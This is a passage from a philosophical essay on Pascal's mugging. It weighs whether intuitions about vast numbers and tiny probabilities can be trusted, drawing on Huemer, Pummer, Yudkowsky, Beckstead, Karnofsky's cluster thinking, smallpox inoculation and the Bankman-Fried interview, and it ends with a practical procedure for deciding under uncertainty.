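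Huemer (2008), in *In defence of repugnance*, applies a similar doubt to Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Suppose that ten billion people each have a life worth 100 units, and that a life barely worth living is worth 0.01. If value simply adds up, a population living such lives is better once it has more than 100 trillion people. Most readers find this hard to believe. Huemer thinks the objection rests only on an intuition, which several factors may distort. He also offers four arguments for the conclusion and says that the theories designed to avoid it have even stranger consequences, so his case doesn't depend only on people's trouble with numbers. *Why we should distrust the repugnant intuition* puts more weight on that trouble. It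 argues that anyone who considers the case has to imagine extraordinarily large quantities and will do so inexactly.

There are similar cases about harm. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with a large number of very mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and each felt by a different person. Many people have the intuition that no number of hangnails could be worse than the torture. Pummer calls philosophers who would discount such an intuition Large Number Sceptics, and he includes Alastair Norcross, who wrote about this sort of case in 1997. They suspect that someone who tries to picture billions of years of hangnails really pictures only hundreds.

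These sceptics accept some claims about large numbers. We can know that seven billion hangnails are worse than 100,000 without imagining either quantity, because more pains are worse if other things are equal. But torture and hangnails also differ in intensity, so we can't use this principle to decide which is worse. Nor can we use it to decide whether to pay the mugger, because the wallet and the promise differ in probability as well as size.

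Yudkowsky's 2007 version of the problem has the largest numbers. He asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for 3↑↑↑3 people (one arrow fewer than in his mugging) each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. He thinks the specks are worse. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), defends a similar conclusion.

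Yudkowsky (2008), in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, bases his answer partly on experiments like those on scope neglect. In one, psychologists in Israel asked people to help pay for a life-saving treatment, either for eight sick children or for one child from the group. The treatment cost the same in both cases, but people gave far more for the single child. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain fails to multiply, not that one child's good fortune is worth less when other children share it. He argues that when lives are at stake, people should do the multiplication themselves.

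He wants people to correct their intuitions against one another, and he gives more weight to the ones that survive reflection. Without any intuitions, he writes, a person would have nothing to reason from, but keeping every specific intuition would lead to circular preferences.

### What a better imagination would change

Pummer accepts that people can't imagine vast numbers but denies that this discredits their judgement. He tries to extrapolate from smaller numbers to what they would think if they could. He is sure that two years of torture are worse than four years of hangnails, and just as sure when the hangnails last 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 years. If the hangnails became worse at some point, he would expect his confidence to fall as he got closer to it. Since it doesn't, he infers that someone who could imagine any number of hangnails would still think the torture worse.

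Pummer considers an opposite extrapolation. Suppose that 10,000 hangnails are worse than one second of torture, 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on at the same rate. If the series continues, some number of hangnails is worse than two years of torture. He answers that many people lose confidence in the series once the torture lasts for minutes.

But the rate in that series reveals a weakness in his argument. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so the torture would be as bad as some 630 billion hangnails, or 1.2 million years of them. 128 years is only about a ten-thousandth of the way to the point where the hangnails become worse, so even someone who believed that hangnails add up would feel sure about every case on Pummer's list.

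The same thing happens with the mugging. Pascal could keep the chance at one in 10 quadrillion and imagine promises of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 happy days. He would feel equally sure about refusing each of them, but expected value also favors refusing, since even 100,000 days at those odds are worth a hundred-billionth of a day. The test is informative only at odds where a prize he can imagine would make the gamble the better option in expected value. At odds of 1 in 100, a chance to save ten people looks worse than saving one for certain, but a chance to save 1,000 looks at least reasonable, so people's judgments do change with the numbers in this case. This suggests that imagining the stakes better would make people somewhat more willing to gamble, though it doesn't show that they would pay the mugger.

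In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) also finds the sceptics' case unconvincing. He replies to Broome and Huemer and discusses what philosophers can learn from scope neglect in valuation surveys and from people's declining sensitivity to additional deaths.

### The tiny probability

Pascal may refuse because the chance is tiny, whatever he thinks of the prize. If so, the second premise of the debunking argument is false. We can check this by raising the mugger's chance of keeping his promise to 10% while keeping the prize at 10¹⁸ happy days. Paying then seems obviously sensible, even though the prize is as hard to imagine as before.

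This shows that the probability matters, but the trouble with large numbers may also play a part, because Pascal's verdict would change in the same way whether or not he could grasp the size of the prize. Suppose that 10¹⁸ days feel to him like a million. At a 10% chance of getting them, he would expect 100,000 days and pay. At a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, he would expect a ten-billionth of a day and refuse.

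Yudkowsky rejects one common-sense judgement and keeps the other. He overrules his intuition about dust specks because it ignores the numbers, but he would not give the mugger five dollars. He also accepts that for any two harms, one much worse than the other, there is some probability so small that he would rather risk the worse harm than suffer the lesser one for certain. This principle doesn't commit him to paying the mugger, because it lets him pick the probability after he knows how bad the harms are, whereas the mugger learns the probability first and then picks the prize. A person who believes in a ceiling on value can accept the principle and still refuse to pay. She can even agree that enough dust specks are worse than torture, as long as the ceiling is higher than the badness of one torture. Yudkowsky believes that harms add up without limit, so he had to look for a fault in the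 probability instead.

A second debunking argument applies if people refuse because the probability is tiny. Wilkinson describes an experiment in which jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its chance of a false match was 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Wilkinson concludes that intuitions about low probabilities, including the intuition against reckless gambles, deserve little weight. Similarly, Beckstead cites a survey about road injuries in which people would pay only 20% more to reduce a risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger reduction is three times as valuable.

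These are clear mistakes because we can compare them with a right answer. An operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm will harm about 100 of every 10,000 patients. Treating 1% as zero is foolish, but it doesn't follow that treating one in 10 quadrillion as zero is too, which is the point in dispute. The jurors' mistake is also more of a problem for someone who wants to pay. Pascal can refuse without knowing whether the chance is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰, but he has to know if he wants to go by expected value, because at 10⁻²⁰ a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth a hundredth of a day, far less than his wallet.

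### Smaller numbers

People also turn down gambles with much smaller prizes. Suppose an official can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion. The gamble is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, ten times as much as the certain rescue. Most people would probably still save the 1,000, even though this case involves no magician they might distrust.

The example is weaker than it looks. Ten trillion is over 1,000 times the number of people now alive, and Broome thought tens of billions were already beyond intuition. A small error could also explain the choice. The gamble breaks even at a trillion lives (1,000 ÷ 10⁻⁹), so an official who undervalues 10 trillion lives by more than a factor of ten will save the 1,000 even if she judges the probability correctly.

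A fairer test would use numbers people can picture, such as saving one life for certain against a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 50,000 people, about enough to fill a large stadium. Pummer thinks some football fans have a decent grasp of a crowd that size. The gamble saves five lives in expectation, and if someone still prefers to save the one person, the reason can't be that the crowd is unimaginable.

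A defender of the debunking argument could answer that people respond too little to numbers of any size, since the shoppers in Atlanta valued 2,000 and 20,000 birds about equally. But widening the first premise in this way also casts doubt on many of the everyday intuitions that Broome needs as the starting point for moral theory.

The stadium case also produces a milder reaction than the mugging. Many people would save the one person, but few would call the gamble mad. The common-sense constraint forbids only extreme violations. Gambles start to look extreme as the prizes grow and the odds lengthen, and intuitions about those gambles are also the hardest to check.

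Repetition makes the official's gamble look better. If a billion officials each saved 1,000 people, they would save a trillion in total. If they all took the gamble independently, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, and each success would save 10 trillion. Many people who would have advised a single official against gambling now find it sensible, even though each official faces the same choice. If the number of other officials is irrelevant, at least one of these two reactions must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The comparison also doesn't apply to the mugger, because his promises would all fail together.

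### Whether value rises in proportion to numbers

The calculation in favour of paying also requires Pascal to believe that 10¹⁸ happy days are 1,000 times as good as 10¹⁵. He can't imagine either quantity, so he can't judge this by intuition. If value levelled off at 10¹⁵ days, the promise would be worth only a tenth of a day in expectation, and he should keep his wallet.

Yudkowsky would reply that Pascal doesn't need to imagine the numbers. The value of saving one life doesn't depend on how many people live elsewhere, so the value of three lives is 1 + 1 + 1, and so on for any number of lives. He also has a practical argument against scope neglect. Someone who will pay the same to save 5,000 lives as to save 50,000 might split $100 among five projects that save 5,000 each, saving 25,000 people when a single project could have saved 50,000 for the same money.

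The practical argument shows only that saving more people is better, which someone who believes in a ceiling on value also accepts. To value lives in strict proportion to their number, we need the stronger principle that an extra life counts the same however many others there are. People find that principle convincing in ordinary cases, and extending it is reasonable, since rejecting it makes choices depend on who lives in distant galaxies. But nobody can check whether it holds for 10¹⁸ lives.

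Huemer would still prefer the principle to the intuition about the mugger. In *Revisionary intuitionism* (2008), he argues that abstract, formal intuitions about value and obligation are often the least open to sceptical attack, and deserve more weight than most intuitions about concrete situations. Beckstead is less confident in abstract principles. He thinks judgements about both general principles and cases are less reliable than most people believe, because philosophers keep finding that principles they were sure of contradict one another.

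### Errors in both directions

The debunking argument works only if people's errors push them towards refusing. Scope neglect does this by making the prize feel smaller than it is. Overconfidence does too. Beckstead cites a study in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and about 46% of the answers fell outside those ranges. If Pascal is similarly overconfident when he dismisses the mugger, his credence in the mugger's claim may be too low.

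Other errors, such as giving a small probability too much weight or thinking only about how frightening a threat is, should make someone *more* willing to pay.

People's refusal doesn't show that the errors favouring refusal are stronger, because people who judged the offer correctly might refuse as well. The experiments also use numbers far smaller than the mugger's. The evidence supports treating the intuition as unreliable, but not as wrong.

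### Which intuition to give up

An unreliable intuition can still help decide between theories, especially when every consistent theory conflicts with some strong intuition. In the second chapter of his dissertation, Beckstead compares the problem to fitting a curve to data, with intuitions as the data. Birnbaum uses a similar comparison to defend exceptions for extreme cases, but Beckstead expects more error in the data and is less willing to adjust a theory to fit them. A scientist with a perfect instrument should reject a curve that misses any point. If the instrument shows "6" whatever it measures, she should ignore it and rely on what she already had reason to believe, including her preference for simple explanations. Beckstead thinks the reliability of moral intuitions lies between these extremes.

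Suppose that intuitions about muggings are right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. A philosopher is 75% confident in a theory that requires paying, and then notices her intuition against it. She is 1.5 times as likely to have that intuition if the theory is wrong as if it is right, so this counterexample should lower her confidence to about 67%, and she should still think the theory is more likely right than wrong.

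She might try to strengthen the case against it with nine more muggings that feel just as absurd. If the ten intuitions were independent, her confidence would drop to about 5%. But they probably have a common cause, so ten may be little better as evidence than one. Beckstead illustrates this with a compass. Taking many readings helps a person find north if the needle wobbles equally to both sides of north, but not if someone has set it to wobble around another direction.

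Beckstead thinks a single counterexample can sometimes refute a theory. His example is the view that the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. It implies that a hell full of people in agony gets better if we add many more people who suffer slightly less. This objection is strong because the theory's supporters never intended that result, they had been thinking about happy people, and everyone is sure that adding miserable lives is bad. The mugging is similar in the first two respects, since few people adopt expected utility because they want to pay muggers, and most of the cases that make it attractive are ordinary gambles. The third applies only partly, because people have firm and well-founded opinions about strangers who ask for money but no experience with one chance in 10 quadrillion.

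The intuitions on the other side face a similar problem. Beckstead describes a series of cases from the philosopher Larry Temkin. In the first step, two people suffer electric shocks for nine years. Each later step doubles the number of people and cuts the time by 10%, which seems to make things worse. By step 33, there are more victims than people now alive, and each suffers for about 16 weeks. By step 200, about 10⁶⁰ people each suffer for a fifth of a second, which seems much better than where the series began. Anyone who dismisses their reaction to the last case because its numbers are huge should also be suspicious of their reactions to most of the steps.

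The devil's offers raise the same problem. After 20 swaps the prize is 10²⁰ years, so anyone who finds the next trade attractive is also relying on a judgement about a vast number.

The debunking argument does less to undermine transitivity, which makes no claim about size or probability. The argument therefore gives a reason to keep transitivity, but no clear reason to keep the trades and give up the refusal. Under Beckstead's method, we judge each theory by how well it does across a wide range of cases, and he warns us to expect "damage control", since no theory will preserve everything we are sure of.

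### Evidence and safeguard

So far the question has been whether the intuition is good evidence that refusing is right. Common sense can also serve as a safeguard against a person's own mistakes. A bank might let a customer withdraw no more than £500 a day, which limits how much a thief can take if he gets hold of her card. The limit may be worth having even though it sometimes stops an honest customer and isn't evidence that the 501st pound would go to a thief.

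One of Beckstead's examples helps separate these two roles, though he uses it only to show that intuition is unreliable. In 2010, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that it would be desirable to eliminate predators, because they cause suffering, if this could be done without seriously harming ecosystems. Some philosophers found this so absurd that they rejected the reasoning behind it. Beckstead thinks they should not have trusted their reaction, because people know little about the suffering of wild animals and the consequences would be vast and unfamiliar. These reasons weaken the intuition as evidence, but they are also strong reasons for a safeguard that would stop someone who is about to start poisoning wolves, since she may have misjudged the effect on the ecosystem and couldn't bring the wolves back.

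The debunking argument directly affects common sense only as evidence about the offer's value. If Pascal can't feel the value of 10¹⁸ happy days, his sense that paying is absurd is weak evidence about whether the offer is good. Whether he should have a rule against such offers depends instead on how often people in his position miscalculate, what they lose when they do, and how many good acts the rule would prevent.

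People's trouble with numbers does affect the last of these. A person who can't appreciate the size of a benefit may see a worthwhile long shot as absurd, and a rule based on her reaction would then block it. This is less likely if she considers the figures for all the options together, since Beckstead notes that scope neglect and probability neglect tend to weaken then. More generally, history shows that common opinion can be wrong even when no large numbers are involved. Widely shared opinion supported slavery and the subjection of women, and eminent philosophers often went along with it. In such a society, a panel of respected people might well have said that nobody should help a slave to escape.

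A safeguard also can't rest on the kind of calculation it is meant to limit. Suppose Pascal adopts a rule against paying muggers and then calculates what he might lose by following it. If his credence in a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is 10⁻¹⁶, refusing loses him 100 days in expectation, and the mugger can raise that loss by promising more. If Pascal lets this count against the rule, he will give it up and lose his wallet. He has to defend the rule on other grounds, such as how often clever strangers have talked people out of their money. Someone certain that we should always maximise expected utility will not accept that defence, but someone who doubts her own calculations has good reason to.

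## Acting when neither the calculation nor the intuition can be trusted

Pascal has reasons to doubt both his credence of one in 10 quadrillion and his feeling that paying would be absurd, but he still has to decide whether to hand over his wallet. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky described two ways of making such decisions. Sequence thinking means building one model of the situation, using a best guess for each part, and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, noting which option each one favours, and giving more weight to the perspectives whose conclusions are more robust, meaning more likely to survive more information and better reasoning.

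### Vaccination and space colonisation

Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to improve the odds that people will eventually colonise space. His imaginary sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar, then marks both estimates down. She takes 50% off the vaccination estimate because the charity may have understated its costs and overstated its evidence, and another 50% for doubts about its competence. The space charity gets four larger discounts:

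- 95% because the calculation is speculative;
- 75% for doubts about competence;
- 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccination charity;
- 95% because charities that do things like vaccination have a better track record.

This leaves a quarter of the vaccination estimate (0.5 × 0.5) and 1/8,000 of the space estimate (0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05). Even after these discounts, the space charity wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher. An estimate that counts everyone who might live on other planets can easily be a million times higher, in which case the space charity wins by a factor of 500.

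A cluster thinker considers the same facts but combines them differently:

| Perspective | Charity it favours | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination's good cost per life saved | Vaccination | Fair |
| Space research's higher value after discounts | Space | Poor |
| Quality of the organisation | Vaccination | Fair |
| Expert opinion | Vaccination | Fair |
| Track record of similar charities | Vaccination | Fair |

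The cluster thinker chooses vaccination, however large the estimate for space is. On Karnofsky's view, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. Pascal could likewise refuse the mugger without changing his credence, because a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days would count for no more than a modest promise from the same man. The common-sense constraint gives the same answer here, but it only vetoes a few extreme acts, while a cluster thinker limits the influence of shaky calculations in all her decisions.

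Karnofsky's main argument for the limit is that one mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) depends on ten claims, and Hanson gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. At 80% each, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the chance falls to about one in 750,000. The estimate can be just as wrong if it leaves out an unlikely condition. Such mistakes usually make an unusual plan look better than it is, so correcting them tends to bring a person back towards familiar options.

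He also points to forecasters, who usually combine several models and try not to let any one dominate. If one part of a forecasting system gave a result 10 billion times larger than the others, its designers would suspect a coding error. In a comment on the post, Owen Cotton-Barratt recommended doing the same with decisions, by re-examining the assumptions behind models when they give very different answers.

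Other commenters thought the limit could hide something important. Robert Wiblin imagined that we believed the solar system was all that existed. The space charity would get top marks for its possible impact but still lose overall. If astronomers then discovered the universe was 10²² times larger, the decision would stay the same, because the charity already had top marks. He suspected that cluster thinkers would make fewer mistakes than sequence thinkers, but would make them when the most was at stake. Karnofsky replied that leaving the decision unchanged could be quite rational, even for someone who maximizes expected value. A larger universe doesn't make the charity's research more likely to work, but it does make success more valuable, and I think Wiblin is right that the added value should count for something.

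Beckstead similarly wanted a method that would let an uncertain worry about a nuclear meltdown outweigh objections that acting on it would be weird, rude and against company policy. He also warned that cluster thinking makes it easy to rationalise, because someone who loses one of ten arguments can say that she has nine left. He advised re-examining the remaining arguments whenever one fails.

### Regression to normality

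Karnofsky often combines cluster thinking with a principle he calls "regression to normality". Under this principle, the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument must be before a person takes it seriously. A cluster thinker can apply the principle by adding "what seems normal is good" to their list of perspectives.

His example is a drunk person who has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height. She may know that she is drunk and reduce the expected value of jumping to allow for it, but she has to use the same impaired judgement to decide how much to reduce it. It would be safer to decide that no argument she thinks of tonight will persuade her to do anything so unusual. Karnofsky says the same about a young child.

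A sober adult has no such obvious sign that her judgement is impaired, and Karnofsky grants that the analogy applies less to people who really are more rational than others, though he adds that people easily overrate their own rationality. The experiments on scope neglect suggest that everyone's judgement is poor when the numbers are as large as the mugger's. They also cast doubt on the intuition against paying, but other evidence supports ordinary behaviour, because people have long kept their wallets and stayed away from ledges and know roughly what happens when they do.

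Karnofsky applies a stricter standard to acts that cause harm. The worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends should be, and a larger claimed benefit does not make up for a less robust case. By this standard, Balfour's Pascal needs little evidence to justify buying a pint but far more to justify a murder. Karnofsky thinks it is sometimes right to cause a clear harm for a more distant benefit. But he also thinks that some historical fanatics let one overriding concern justify terrible acts, and gives Marxist reasoning as an example. Cluster thinking would not reliably have stopped them, because a person can overrate the robustness of her own theory. Deferring to what is normal can also make people conform to terrible conventions.

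This last danger matters because Karnofsky believes that most people defer to normality far too much, while effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, defer too little. He would like to see more sequence thinking in the world as a whole, since it produces ideas that conventional opinion would have ruled out. He was slow to accept several ideas that he later thought extremely important, including that aid is more cost-effective in poor countries than in rich ones, because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He later realised how thoroughly people had researched them.

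He compromises by using sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He would also bet on a new idea that is probably flawed, as long as the bet helps people test and improve the idea and doesn't get in the way of a more promising one. When he and his colleagues started GiveWell, they expected to be wrong about many things, but they could try it without putting their careers at risk. Paying the mugger is also a small bet, but Pascal would probably learn only that the man was lying, which he already believed.

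### A plan made before the mugger arrives

The drunk person would have done better to make a rule while she was sober. In a dialogue, Russell considers whether Pascal can protect himself this way. Arnauld warns Pascal that a gang of muggers is looking for people who maximize expected utility and put no limit on value. Pascal welcomes the news because he expects to gain from every mugging. He is willing to bind himself to a plan for tomorrow, but he doesn't see why the plan should differ from what he would choose at the time.

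Arnauld answers that Pascal may misjudge the evidence in a dark alley. Suppose two types of mugger are equally common, one with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other with a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can only guess at random which type he is facing. Whatever he guesses, the average chance of honesty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate, then promises just enough happy days to make the offer look worth 1.5 Utils, compared with 1 Util for the wallet.

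- If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. The offer is really worth about 0.75 Utils, so Pascal should plan to refuse it.
- If Pascal guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. The offer is really worth about 7,500 Utils, so Pascal should plan to accept it.

After allowing for his mistakes, Pascal plans to refuse muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. He calls this bizarre, but it follows from the model, because a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The plan wouldn't have saved his wallet in Bostrom's story either, because that offer looked worth 100 Utils, and half of that is still much more than 1.

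Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average. Arnauld agrees, but says real people can judge honesty to some extent, and may be wrong about how far to trust their own judgement.

Arnauld also suggests one reason people might overestimate tiny probabilities. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and Pascal is equally likely to guess 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁴. He is as likely to guess ten times too low as ten times too high, but his average guess is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the true probability.

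This doesn't always justify a discount, because the true probability is uncertain in the same lopsided way. In Arnauld's main example, Pascal expects the true probability to be around 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the error in his estimates has a standard deviation of three. Arnauld tells him to divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. But expected utility depends on the mean, which is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹² with these settings, so Pascal should *raise* his estimate. If both standard deviations were one order of magnitude, he should divide it by about 27. He can't tell whether to raise or lower his estimate without knowing how large his errors usually are, and nobody has a record of their errors at odds like these.

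Arnauld admits that even a large discount would be finite, so expecting to make mistakes can justify a plan to refuse some offers, but not all of them. A plan to refuse every mugger needs another justification, such as knowing that a gang is targeting people like Pascal.

The argument is more useful to a donor choosing between mosquito nets and a speculative project, because nobody is raising the payoff to overcome her discount. Suppose she calculates that the project is ten times as good as the nets. If she has good evidence that she overestimates such projects by a factor of 27, she should buy the nets.

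### Smallpox inoculation

Anyone who defers to common sense should also know how it can go wrong. Smallpox inoculation is a well-documented example. Doctors put material from a smallpox sore into a healthy person's skin, which usually caused a mild illness and gave lifelong immunity, but sometimes killed the patient. *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* puts the death rate from natural smallpox between one in 18 and one in four, depending on the time and place, and notes that most people caught it before adulthood. Parents who had a child inoculated accepted a small immediate risk of death to avoid a larger one later.

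In 1721 Cotton Mather, a minister who had read about the use of inoculation in Turkey, interested the Massachusetts doctor Zabdiel Boylston in trying it. *Remarks on the Early History of Medicine in America* describes how other doctors, clergymen and angry crowds opposed Boylston. He went ahead anyway, starting with his own son and two Black servants.

Better evidence came in 1722, when James Jurin published tables comparing deaths from inoculation with deaths from natural smallpox. *The prevention and eradication of smallpox* calls this a particularly important contribution. A later *Report from the Committee of the House of Commons* cites Jurin and others for a death rate of one in six from the natural disease. Supporters of inoculation eventually claimed that it killed only one patient in 300 or even 500. Murray, in *Mr. Murray on Small-Pox and Vaccination* (1812), was sceptical because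 he knew of several deaths. But even if inoculation had killed one in 50, it would have been about eight times safer than catching smallpox.

If Boylston had followed the constraint and consulted only his neighbours, he would probably have given up. But people in China had used inoculation for centuries, and it was widespread in the Ottoman Empire and the Arab world. A panel that included people from these places would have found it much less shocking. People could also count the deaths among those who were inoculated and those who caught smallpox naturally, so the case for inoculation didn't depend on an unimaginable payoff.

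The critics had some good points too. Inoculated patients could infect others, and *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, an 1811 letter, describes a child whose inoculation in 1796 led to 17 other people catching the disease, eight of whom died. *Urban inoculation and the decline of smallpox mortality in eighteenth‐century cities* (Davenport, Boulton and Schwarz, 2015) concludes that inoculation was not enough to reduce smallpox deaths in large towns. Boylston's first three patients were also in a poor position to refuse. By Karnofsky's standard, he needed a stronger case to experiment on them than on himself.

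### Double or nothing with the world

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave an example of following expected value too far. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

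Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He asked to assume that the two Earths would not interact and wondered how anyone could know that these were the odds, but then accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

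Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so expected value always favours playing again:

| Rounds | Worlds after winning every round | Chance of survival | Expected number of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.24 |

After ten rounds, the player has gained about a fifth of a world in expectation but has almost certainly destroyed everything. Correcting the estimate can't help, because Cowen stipulated the odds, but a ceiling on value could. The eight billion people now alive are worth about 0.44 under the formula n/(n + 10¹⁰), while a 51% chance of 16 billion is worth about 0.31, so a person with this ceiling would refuse the first round. The constraint would also forbid it, since hardly anyone would accept a 49% chance of ending the world for any prize.

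Outside the thought experiment, the question Bankman-Fried put aside would matter most. Someone who thought she had a 51% chance of winning would only need to have overestimated her chances by slightly more than one percentage point for the game to have a negative expected value.

FTX later collapsed, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reproduces a live report from the sentencing, in which Judge Lewis Kaplan said Bankman-Fried would bet all life on the planet on a coin toss. The judge also said that Bankman-Fried knew his trading firm, Alameda, was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas.

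The interview doesn't prove that expected value reasoning caused the fraud. People misuse other people's money for many reasons, and someone who gives a reckless answer to a thought experiment can still be honest in business. FTX's collapse doesn't prove that its founder's bets were bad when he made them, just as the later success of vaccination doesn't prove that Boylston was right to act when he did, because outcomes also depend on luck.

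We also can't learn from two cases how often common sense is right. Historians remember the unpopular treatment that worked, but hardly anyone records the absurd proposals that sensible people ignored. To find out whether the constraint does more good than harm, we would need to know how many acts it would have blocked and how many of those would have turned out well. Neither case involved a single bet at odds like one in 10 quadrillion, so we can learn more from them about how people misjudge risks than about what a Pascal's mugging is worth.

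### A procedure for deciding

GiveWell's practice is a useful guide for less extreme decisions. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) describes the organisation's calculations as its most important perspective, but GiveWell also considers expert opinion, track records and whether the case for a programme makes intuitive sense. If a result seems wrong, its researchers try to find the input responsible instead of simply reducing the total. For example, its model reduced the estimated benefit of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad because of insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. That seemed implausible, and GiveWell concluded that noisy test data had probably exaggerated the difference. The researchers also question their intuition when it conflicts with a model, and work "from both directions" until the two roughly agree.

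A person who can't fully trust either her calculation or her intuition can take these steps in order:

1. Investigate before deciding. Find the guess that matters most and try a higher and a lower value. In an illustrative model for Uganda, GiveWell estimated that nets were 18 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, with a range from 7 to 27 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Nets beat cash throughout that range. If an act is worthwhile at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ but not at 10⁻²⁰, and there is no way to find out which is closer, the calculation should not decide the matter. Be especially suspicious of anyone who demands an answer on the spot.

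2. Ask other people to challenge both the plan and the reasons for rejecting it. Include someone from outside your own circle, and preferably someone with experience of similar acts. Tell them who could be harmed and where the probability came from. If nearly all of them still say that nobody should do it, apply the constraint and refuse, however large the payoff is.

3. If the act passes that test, start with a small step that you can reverse and learn from. Suppose that Cowen's game let a player stake 1% of what she had in each round. She would still have about 90% of the world after losing ten times in a row. Her expected gain over ten rounds would be only 0.2%, compared with 22% for staking everything, which is the price of playing safely. If there is no small or reversible first step, or if other people would bear the harm, ask for much stronger evidence. Judge a delay in the same way,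 because waiting during an epidemic can also cost lives that nobody can bring back.

4. Write down what you decided, why, and what evidence would change your mind. A donor who gives a tenth of her income to a group that plans for pandemics might decide to stop if outside experts find no use for its work within two years, and to consider giving more if a health agency adopts its plans. Pascal could write that he will reconsider if a mugger moves the planets, but not if a mugger offers him more happy days.
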